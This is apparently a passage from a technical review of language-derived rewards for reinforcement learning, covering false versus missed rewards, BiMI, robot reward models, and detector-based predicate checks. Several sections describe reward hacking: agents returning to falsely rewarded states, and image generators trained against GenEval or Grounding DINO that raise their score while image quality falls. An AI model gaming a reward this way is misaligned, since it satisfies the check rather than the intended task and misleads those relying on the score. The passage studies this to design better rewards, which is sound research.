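An agent can keep exploring after a missed success, but even a small false reward can outweigh a large true one. Suppose that finishing a task gives a reward of 1 after 200 steps, while a wrong state 10 steps away gives a reward of 0.1 at every step. If a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, finishing is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, while staying in the wrong state is worth about 9.

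*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* makes this argument formal by treating the language reward as a guess h(s) at the total reward still obtainable from state s. If V*(s) is the true amount under the best policy, a false positive is a state where h(s) is greater than V*(s). An earlier theorem splits the agent's shortfall from the best policy into a part caused by imperfect learning and a part caused by the guesses. Apart from a constant factor, the second part is at most

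E_best[ Σₜ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)) ] + E_agent[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ*(sₜ)) ]

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and β runs from 0, where the guesses have full weight, to 1, where they have none. Ṽ* is the highest total reward obtainable when the reward includes the guesses. The first average is over states the best policy visits, and the second over states the agent visits.

Guesses that are too low increase the first sum, but the harm is limited because the best policy's route doesn't depend on them. Guesses that are too high increase the second sum, and these errors accumulate because the agent seeks out states with high guesses.

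The second sum can't be positive if the guesses are pessimistic, which means that in every state

maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ E h(s′) ] ≥ h(s)

The condition is that looking one step ahead never gives a lower total than the guess itself. The researchers prove that a single overestimate can break this condition even when the guesses for all the following states are cautious.

However, a missed reward can also break it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the correct values are 0.81 for the current state and 0.9 for the best next one. If the model misses the next state and every following state gets a guess of 0, looking ahead gives 0, which is less than 0.81. The theory therefore supports consistently cautious rewards, but doesn't establish that misses are always safer than false positives.

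Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers computed the instruction reward directly from the game's coordinates, which removed all vision errors, and then added errors on purpose. One faulty version also gave small rewards for coming near a target, and the other rewarded instructions in any order. The curiosity bonus in this experiment comes from a different method, RND.

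| Extra rewards | Learning speed (area under the curve) | Reached the exit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0 |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100 |
| Curiosity | 0.550 | 100 |
| Curiosity and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100 |
| Curiosity and rewards for coming near | 0.183 | 73.3 |
| Curiosity and rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7 |

Using curiosity alone is equivalent to adding an instruction reward that misses every success. Missing every success therefore lowered the learning speed from 0.608 to 0.550, while the two kinds of false reward lowered it to 0.183 and 0.051.

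Agents rewarded for completing instructions in any order kept heading for the exit, as the last instruction told them to, without first fetching the key that opens it. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but few agents did so. In this case, ignoring composition was enough by itself to ruin the learning.

Even the perfect instruction reward had a drawback. Agents that had only the instructions took the longer route the expert had described, while curious agents found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope.

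### Smaller and rarer rewards

The researchers' remedy, BiMI, changes how the score becomes a reward and leaves the tuned encoders as they are. An instruction pays out only once, when the score passes a threshold, and the agent then moves on to the next. This puts an end to collecting small rewards step after step. BiMI also reduces the payment for instructions that seem to succeed too often:

reward = max(0, 1 − p) if the score passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

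Here p is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the score for that instruction passed. If "climb the ladder" passed on 40% of steps, regardless of what the agent was doing, its reward is 0.6. An instruction that passed on 2% of steps has a reward of 0.98.

The threshold comes from the scores of matching examples and is meant to accept at least 90% of them. This limits missed rewards but doesn't limit how many wrong states are rewarded. If upside-down stacks score as high as correct ones, about 90% of them will also pass.

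| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, single payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

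BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67% on average and ELLM- by 22%, but most of the gains came from Minigrid, where Pixl2R's score tripled. In Crafter, BiMI made both models worse. Agents there have to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, which the frequency penalty discourages.

Compared with no extra reward, the language reward hurt performance in Minigrid and Montezuma's Revenge, but with BiMI it helped in Minigrid and helped slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. BiMI combined with curiosity clearly beat curiosity alone in Montezuma's Revenge (0.267 and 0.279 against 0.174), roughly equalled it in Minigrid and stayed far below it in Crafter.

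For the two stacks, BiMI would reduce the effect of the scoring error without correcting it. If an agent always built the upside-down stack, p would rise and the agent's reward would shrink. The same would happen to an agent that always built the right stack, because p measures how often the score passes, not how often it is wrong.

### Robot rewards trained on mismatched instructions

Several recent robot rewards are trained with videos paired with the wrong instructions as negative examples, and most no longer use a plain cosine as the score. For *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP's encoders on captioned robot videos, applying CLIP's contrastive loss to whole videos instead of single images. They found that comparing two separate embeddings with a cosine lost too much information about whether the robot had finished, so their model feeds the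 image features and the caption into another network that outputs the score.

They also added 1,600 videos of failed attempts, made by replacing many of an expert's actions with random ones. These videos show the right objects but the wrong outcome, so the model can't reject them by recognising the objects alone. As in FuRL, another loss term trains the model to score later stages of a successful attempt above earlier ones.

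Alakuijala and colleagues trained one version of their model on 40 Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others. On the four harder tasks, agents given both the learned reward and a reward for finishing succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 42% for agents rewarded only for finishing. On the two easier tasks, the figures were 58% and 39%, with wide margins of error. LIV, which scores single images, reached 63% on the harder tasks and 30% on the easier ones. The model can therefore guide agents towards goals it wasn't trained on, although all six tasks come from the same simulated family as the training tasks.

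Relabelling is an easier way to get examples of failure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tuned generative models on robot recordings, most of which showed successes. It kept each video but replaced the instruction with one that the robot had failed or only nearly fulfilled. It also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. This produced 54,135 examples, and the models learned to score the progress in each from 1 to 5.

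For the blocks, relabelling would provide an ideal hard negative without any new video, because a video of a robot putting blue on red is a failure at "put the red block on the blue block". The fixed scores also make different videos comparable. For that instruction, the blue-on-red video has to get a 1 and a red-on-blue video has to get a 5. If the data contain both stacks, training on swapped instructions therefore also trains the image test.

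The two tuned models ranked first and fourth of 22 on a test of 2,831 robot episodes, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, rewards from the larger tuned model led to more success than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less than those from a person. Lee and colleagues also found that reward models with smaller errors on held-out episodes produced better agents in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This looks more encouraging than the Crafter result, where high precision coincided with poor agents, perhaps because those agents strayed further from the data used to test the reward.

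Two systems from August 2026 train on similar mismatches. *CounterAlign* (2026) pairs an expert's actions with instructions for a different task and trains a reward model to detect the mismatch. *RynnValue* (2026), which estimates how far a robot is from finishing, trains on mismatched videos and instructions so that it doesn't predict smooth progress towards a goal the robot isn't pursuing.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed tests on new tasks. Its reward model passes frozen image and text embeddings to a small trainable network that estimates progress from 0 to 1. The training target rises steadily to 1 for a video that matches the instruction and stays at 0 for an unrelated one. The model also trains on videos that run forwards and then backwards, with a target that falls during the backward part, so that estimated progress should drop when, for example,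 a robot grasps a cup and then appears to let go. The tuned CLIP models in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* failed to detect a similar reversal.

The comparison included LIV before and after tuning on the same robot data, which shows how tuning affects a contrastive model. The table's first column gives the correlation between reward and time in successful videos of 17 new Meta-World tasks. The second gives the rank correlation between the rewards and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts.

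| Reward | Progress in successful videos | Order of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LIV | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| LIV, tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.64 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Fine-tuning made LIV much better, even on tasks that weren't in its training data. But the tuned model's results varied widely when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, for example from "close the door" to "shut the door". ReWiND was much more stable to these changes.

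The second column shows why successful videos alone are a poor test. Video-Language Critic followed the progress of successful attempts better than tuned LIV did, but tended to rank failures above successes. Zhang and colleagues had trained it on only five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, far fewer than in its original study. ReWiND's correlation with the true order fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they removed the backward videos from its training. They didn't try removing the unrelated videos, so how much the mismatches themselves help is unknown here too.

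Agents trained with ReWiND reached 79% success on eight new simulated tasks, about twice the rate for Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. In both cases, the agents had some help from a starting policy learned from demonstrations and a bonus for true success, which a person judged.

One of the five real-robot tasks was "put the orange cup on the red plate", which the researchers chose because it involved a new spatial relation between objects. This task is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an unseen combination. But a robot is unlikely to put the plate on the cup by accident, so a reward that ignored the order of the nouns could still have taught the task. The negatives were also random, unrelated videos, and few would have shown the right objects in the wrong arrangement.

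## Splitting a goal into predicates checked by object detectors

The rewards described so far mostly give a whole image or video a single score. A reward can instead split the goal into predicates and check each one separately. For the two blocks, the predicates are that a red block is present, a blue block is present, and the red block is on the blue one. Object detectors find the blocks, and a simple geometric test determines which is on top.

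### From a sentence to a test

A parser or a language model first breaks "a red block on a blue block" into objects, attributes and relations. If a and b stand for the two objects, the result is

block(a), red(a), block(b), blue(b), on(a, b)

An open-vocabulary detector, which accepts descriptions in words, then searches the image for "red block" and "blue block". Older detectors recognise only a fixed list of categories. For each match, the detector returns a confidence score and a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses the object. An object counts as found if its confidence score is above a threshold.

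The positions of the boxes settle the relation. Let (x_a, y_a) be the centre of the box around a, with y increasing upwards. For "on top of", Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, use the rule

on(a, b) is true if |x_a − x_b| < ε₁ and y_b < y_a < y_b + ε₂

The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ exclude objects that are too far to the side or too far above. Suppose the tolerances are 5 and 12 pixels, the red block is at (50, 30) and the blue block is at (51, 20). The centres are 1 pixel apart horizontally and 10 vertically, so they satisfy the rule. In the upside-down stack, the red block is at (51, 20) and the blue block is at (50, 30), so the rule fails because 20 is not greater than 30.

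The last step joins the conditions with a logical "and". The reward is 1 if the detector finds both blocks and on(a, b) is true, and 0 otherwise.

This restores the arrangement because "on" is now a test with two ordered arguments. Swapping the nouns in the sentence turns on(a, b) into on(b, a), and the two can't both be true of the same boxes, since y_a can't be both above and below y_b. With cosine similarity, the two sentences can both have high scores for the same image.

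The remaining errors come from the parser, the detector and the geometry. For example, the rule above is also satisfied when the gripper holds the red block just above the blue one. Adding a predicate that requires an open gripper would exclude that case, but someone has to anticipate it.

The idea is older than CLIP. *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (2018) describes training robots to pick up and place objects, using a reward that combined a sentence parser, two object detectors and a small network that scored the objects' spatial relation from their bounding boxes.

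### How detection errors combine

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three predicates is right 95% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and that their errors are independent. The correct stack then passes all three tests with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. The upside-down stack violates only the last condition, so it passes if that test is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95², or about 4.5%.

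An agent may produce many images of the wrong stack, and each one could trigger a false reward. Over 100 frames, the probability of at least one false reward is 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. A simple safeguard is to give the reward only after three positive frames in a row.

| True state | One frame passes | At least one of 100 frames passes | Three in a row pass within 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
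| All conditions true | 86% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One condition false | 4.5% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Two conditions false | 0.2% | 21% | Below 0.001% |

The safeguard costs little, since the correct stack has to wait about four frames on average for its reward instead of just over one.

The three-frame rule depends on errors being independent from one frame to the next, and they often aren't. A shadow that makes the blue block look red will still be there in the next frame. If errors lasted for ten frames at a time, 100 frames would give only ten separate chances for an error, and the wrong stack would earn a false reward 37% of the time, with or without the rule. Training makes this worse, because agents tend to return to states that earn false rewards.

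Longer goals mainly cause more missed successes. If each of n predicates is checked with accuracy p, a correct state passes with probability pⁿ, and a state with one false condition passes with probability (1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹. The correct state is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely to pass, whatever n is. At 95% accuracy this ratio is 19, but a correct state passes all ten checks of a ten-predicate goal only 60% of the time.

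### Joining conditions or adding them up

A reward could also add up the predicates, with a third of a point for each. Two blocks lying apart would then earn 2/3, the upside-down stack 2/3 and the correct stack 1. The correct stack still earns the most, but the agent has less to gain from building it and could lose reward by trying. If a failed attempt knocks one block off the table and leaves a reward of 1/3, trying is better than leaving the blocks alone only if it succeeds more than half the time. Under "and", two blocks lying apart earn 0, so a failed attempt can't lower the reward.

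If the predicates return confidences instead of yes or no, adding them can even rank a wrong stack above a correct one. Suppose the upside-down stack gets confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, and the correct stack, partly hidden by the gripper, gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The averages are 0.67 and 0.63, so the wrong stack scores higher, because its two clearly visible blocks make up for the failed relation. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.09 and 0.25, which puts the correct stack first. A product acts like a soft "and", since one low value pulls down the whole score.

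*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of scoring how well generated images match their prompts. For each object, attribute and relation in a prompt, a generative vision-language model gave the probability that the image showed it correctly. The paper combined these probabilities using either an ordinary average or a geometric mean, which is a root of their product. Images that people had called correct scored above those they had called incorrect 93.0% of the time with the average and 94.5% with the geometric mean, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. The differences are small, but they favour splitting the prompt and treating the parts as joint requirements.

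Partial credit can give a high score to an image generator that usually fails the full prompt. In the same study, human judges found that the best generator got 85.3% of the individual details right but only 35.8% of the complete prompts.

Adding the predicate scores gives an untrained policy some reward to learn from. An arm that moves at random will almost never stack two blocks, so a strict "and" may give no reward during training. The arms trained with FuRL never learned to pick and place for much the same reason. Most working systems therefore reward some intermediate steps.

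### Geometry as a source of captions

Mahmoudieh and colleagues used geometric rules to tune a contrastive reward model. Their agents' reward came from this model, not directly from object positions.

They began with the original CLIP and used it only to locate objects. For each phrase, such as "red block", Grad-CAM produced a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected CLIP's score, and they took the hottest point as the object's position. They preferred this to an ordinary detector, Mask R-CNN, which did not detect the blocks at all in their simulator.

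Mahmoudieh and colleagues then used a table of nine rules, including one for "on top of", to turn the positions into captions for images with randomly placed objects and robot arms. They trained both encoders on these pairs with CLIP's usual contrastive loss. They say they started from CLIP's pretrained weights, but also report that training from scratch on the new data worked well. During reinforcement learning, the tuned model compared the current image with the goal sentence and some negative sentences, and the agent received a reward of 1 if the goal sentence scored highest and 0 otherwise.

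The method therefore combines three repairs. Predicates supply the data for task fine-tuning, and a list of wrong goals is used to turn the scores into a reward. It probably works because the simulated images contain the same few objects in different arrangements, so most of the wrong captions and images in each batch are hard negatives. The contrastive loss then trains the model to pick the right image for a caption as well as the right caption for an image, while training on altered captions alone trains only the latter.

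The arms learned three tasks, each involving two objects in a single plane: pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one. In all three, agents with the tuned reward did as well as agents whose reward was computed from the true positions in the simulator. Agents trained on plain CLIP scores failed every time. Results are averaged over three random seeds per task.

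Mahmoudieh and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to testing swapped nouns than any described earlier. They trained one agent for each of 18 goals, which combined three relations (left, right and on top) with every ordered pair of red, green and yellow, so both "red on yellow" and "yellow on red" were included. They then trained a single policy to imitate all 18 agents, with the goal sentence as an input, and scored it by how many of 100 steps the objects spent in the correct arrangement.

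| Policy's information about the goal | The 18 training goals | 18 new goals with a blue block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 14.8 |
| A number for each training goal | 26.7 | 17.2 |
| The goal sentence | 29.9 | 22.4 |

The policy clearly used the sentence, even for a colour it had never seen. But these averages combine all the goals, so they don't show how often the arm built a stack upside down. They also measure the final policy rather than the reward, although the agents it imitated had learned from that reward alone.

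### Predicates written as code

In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the predicates as short programs. They showed it images of the start and end of a task and asked it to infer the task, divide it into steps and write code to check each step. The programs find objects by colour and outline. For example, they treat a red shape with three corners as the agent in a grid game, and a red block counts as being in a green bowl if their outlines overlap. The programs run without GPT-4, so they add little compute to training, and a person can read them to see why a state earned a reward.

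Across five sets of tasks, GPT-4 made 59 failed attempts while producing 20 working programs, only two of which worked the first time. The program for finding an M-shaped object failed 11 times before it worked.

To catch such mistakes automatically, Venuto and colleagues ran each program on 2 recordings of an expert and 100 of an agent acting at random. To pass, a program had to mark every step complete for the expert and, as a check for false positives, only rarely mark a step complete for the random agent. If a program failed, GPT-4 tried again.

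If none of 100 random attempts triggers the reward, the rate of false successes in random play is probably below about 3%. But for stacking, a program that also accepts upside-down stacks would pass this check, because an arm moving at random hardly ever builds a stack of any kind. Testing the program on a few recordings of upside-down stacks would catch this error.

The resulting reward function gives 1/n for each of n steps, once each and in order. In a grid game where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, agents with these extra rewards solved a version that agents with only the game's own reward never solved. In two simulated tasks of moving a block to a target, the extra rewards generally improved success. On the tasks with bowls and boxes, Venuto and colleagues did not train agents and only checked whether better policies received higher rewards. On two of these three tasks, the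 expert's reward barely differed from that of a version that acted randomly 30% of the time.

Some of the checks could easily pass by accident. The program for picking up the key tests whether the key has disappeared from the image, which would also happen if something covered it. Venuto and colleagues report trouble with shadows, overlapping objects and objects of similar colours, as in Meta-World, where the robot arm is almost the same colour as the things it handles.

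### Do the checks agree with people?

The largest tests of detector-based predicates come from research on image generators. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) automatically tests whether a generated image matches its prompt. A detector finds the objects, and the test compares the centres of their bounding boxes to determine whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. An image passes only if it meets every requirement.

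To check the colours, the program cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose between phrases such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a blue cup". Leaving only one object in the picture avoids CLIP's main weakness, which is attaching a colour to the wrong object.

Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with human annotators' judgements of 1,200 images. They also tested a yes-or-no version of the cosine score, using a large CLIP model and the best threshold for each type of prompt.

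| Images | Predicates agree with people (%) | Cosine agrees with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 83 | 80 |
| The 860 on which all annotators agreed | 91 | 87 |

Two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The cosine was slightly better on single objects and their colours, while the predicates were better on pairs of objects, counts, positions and pairs of colours. Their lead reached 22 points on counts and was also large on positions. One would expect this pattern if a cosine mainly reflects what is in a picture.

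The agreement has since declined. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 new judgements on images from eight generators and compared the overall scores.

| Image generator | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4 | 93.1 |

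GenEval must have wrongly rejected at least 17.7% of the Gemini images. It may also have accepted some bad ones, since wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the difference between the two totals. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem with its own images. When GPT-5.5 re-examined those that GenEval had failed, it judged some to be correct in every category, including positions and colours.

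Kamath and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed detector, which was trained on ordinary photographs and performs poorly on the newer images. An agent could cause the same problem during training, because its images change as it improves while the detector stays the same. Mistaken rejections are usually less harmful than false rewards, though.

### Training against a detector

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning, using GenEval's detector-based checks as the reward. The generator is the agent, and it receives one reward for each finished image. It gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or colour is also right.

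| GenEval category (share correct) | Before | After | Before, new objects | After, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Two objects with different colours | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The right-hand columns come from a separate run that trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others. The gains on the new objects are smaller but still large, so what the generator learned about positions wasn't limited to the objects it trained on. Partial credit did no visible harm, presumably because the untrained generator already got a quarter of the positions right and could easily discover the full reward, an advantage that a robot learning to stack blocks would rarely have.

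The same detector provided both the reward and the test, so some of the rise from 0.24 to 0.99 may come from generating images that suit the detector. Scores still improved, but by much less, on another benchmark with different objects and relations. There, the score for positions in the image plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and the score for positions in depth rose from 0.374 to 0.447.

Liu and colleagues also found a clear sign of gaming. They normally train with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Without it, the GenEval score still reached 0.95, but a measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the GenEval score was about the same and quality was 4.01.

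*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained a different generator on a reward from Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector. The reward rose steadily while scores for image quality and human preference fell. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the middle, and some contained bent or duplicated objects. The researchers then used the detector to score 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with such flaws. Both images got the same score in 143 pairs, the clean image scored higher in 46, and the flawed one scored higher in 13.

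Many of those ties may be correct for the predicates being checked, because a badly drawn bird can still be above a pair of scissors. But the reward leaves out everything the predicates don't mention, and training will make those things worse if that raises the reward. Hong and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a reward for images without visible flaws. For the robot, the equivalent would be to add conditions, such as leaving the other objects on the table where they were.

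Detectors may be harder to fool in a robot's reward than in these experiments, because a generator can choose every pixel while a robot can change the image only through physical actions. But a robot that receives a reward at every frame has many more chances to exploit a detector's error.

### When the detector mixes up attributes

The geometric rule is only as accurate as the labels on the boxes. If the detector swaps the labels of the red and blue blocks, the rule will reward the upside-down stack and reject the correct one. The detector, instead of the cosine similarity, now has to link attributes to the right objects.

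Open-vocabulary detectors have this weakness. *DSAA* (2026) reports that even advanced ones such as Grounding DINO get much worse on FG-OVD, a benchmark that tests whether they can distinguish descriptions of the same kind of object with different attributes. Part of the problem is that they link attributes to the wrong objects. Given the prompt "red cup" and a scene with a white cup and a red plate, a detector might return the cup because the noun fits, or the plate because the colour does. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review, found detectors much more reliable on categories than on attributes. They did better on colour and material than on pattern and transparency, which is mildly encouraging for coloured blocks.

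Training a detector on attributes helps, but it can weaken general detection. In *GUIDED* (2026), such training raised the detector's score on FG-OVD from 46.8 to 66.4 but lowered its score on LVIS, a general detection benchmark, from 41.8 to 36.2. Training on both kinds of data together avoided this drop, with scores of 65.5 on FG-OVD and 41.9 on LVIS.

Another solution, used by GenEval, is to detect blocks first and then check the colour of each one. *SANEval* (2026) describes a more flexible version for judging generated images. It crops the image to each detected object and asks a generative model a question such as "What color is the dress?" An object that the detector misses scores zero.

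Cropping works less well for objects that touch, because the crop around one block may include an edge of the other unless the program also masks the surroundings. Ghosh and colleagues found that overlapping objects of the same type can end up in a single merged box, which could happen with two stacked blocks. GenEval's high agreement with people is weak evidence about this case, since its prompts with two colours use two different kinds of object and its prompts about position don't mention colour.

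Detectors can also fail when a description includes a relation between objects. Given "suitcase on the conveyor belt", the *GUIDED* detector can pick a neighbouring suitcase, because the belt may lie outside every suitcase's bounding box. A pipeline can avoid this by detecting suitcases and belts separately, then using their geometry to check whether a suitcase is on a belt.

### Hidden and distant objects

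Bounding boxes don't record depth, so a rule based on them can fail to distinguish "on" from "behind". Suppose a level camera is half a metre above the table and one metre from a blue block 4 cm high. With a typical lens (a focal length of 400 pixels), the centre of a red block stacked on the blue one appears 16 pixels above the blue block's centre. If the red block is on the table 10 cm behind the blue one, its centre appears about 17 pixels above. No tolerances in the rule for "on top of" would reliably separate the two cases.

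A depth camera solves this because it measures the distance to each block, 1 metre for one and 1.1 metres for the other. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used extra viewpoints instead. Their rules for "in front of" and "behind" need a camera at the side, and their rules for "close to" and "inside of" need a camera angled down at 45 degrees.

Both objects also have to be visible to the camera. From directly above, a red block hides the blue block underneath it, so the detector finds only one block and a perfect stack gets a reward of 0. Venuto and colleagues handled hidden objects by storing the positions of objects that should not move. That would work for the blue block as long as the arm never pushes it.

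Even when both objects are visible, their bounding boxes can be too crude to capture a spatial relation. Kamath and colleagues note that GenEval would probably mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong because the two boxes overlap heavily. "In", "around" and "leaning against" raise similar difficulties.

### Goals without boxes

Some goals don't divide into separate objects. Crossed arms, one of the poses the CLIP-trained humanoid failed to learn, depend on joint angles, and you can tell very little about those from a box around each arm. But the goal can still be split into conditions if the reward is computed using the body's position.

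Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GROVE*, had a language model write such conditions as code that reads the simulated body's joints directly. They combined the result with a CLIP-based score in a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × (CLIP-based score) + w₂ × (score from the written constraints)

In the CLIP-based part, a small network predicts CLIP's image embedding from the pose, which avoids rendering an image at every step. The network was trained on 1.7 million realistically rendered figures to make up for the simulator's artificial look. The CLIP score is also used to check the code. If the score falls eight times in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes new constraints.

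Thirty people rated the movements that resulted from instructions such as "conduct the orchestra" on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reward | How well the movement fulfilled the instruction |
|---|---|
| CLIP on simulator images | 6.1 |
| CLIP embedding predicted from the pose | 6.8 |
| Written constraints | 6.7 |
| CLIP on simulator images, with constraints | 7.0 |
| Predicted embedding, with constraints | 7.9 |
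| The same, but constraints never rewritten | 7.3 |

The two parts together did better than either alone. The constraints are precise about joints but can miss what a movement should look like, while the CLIP-based score captures the overall look but can miss errors in the joints. Cui and colleagues add the two parts, so a good score on one can compensate for a poor score on the other. The result is therefore evidence for combining two kinds of reward, but not for a strict "and", which would require both parts to be satisfied.

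In a direct comparison, a humanoid trained with GROVE to bow at a right angle was rated 6.3. One trained with the method of Rocamonde and colleagues was rated 1.7 with the simulator's original textures and 3.5 with improved ones. This difference can't be attributed to the written constraints alone, because GROVE also replaces CLIP's embeddings of simulator images with predicted ones.

Another instruction was to fold the arms over the chest. The CLIP-based score and the constraint score both rose faster when the agent trained on the two rewards combined than when it trained on either alone. These scores measure how well the agent satisfied its own reward, which is weaker evidence than a person confirming that the arms were folded.
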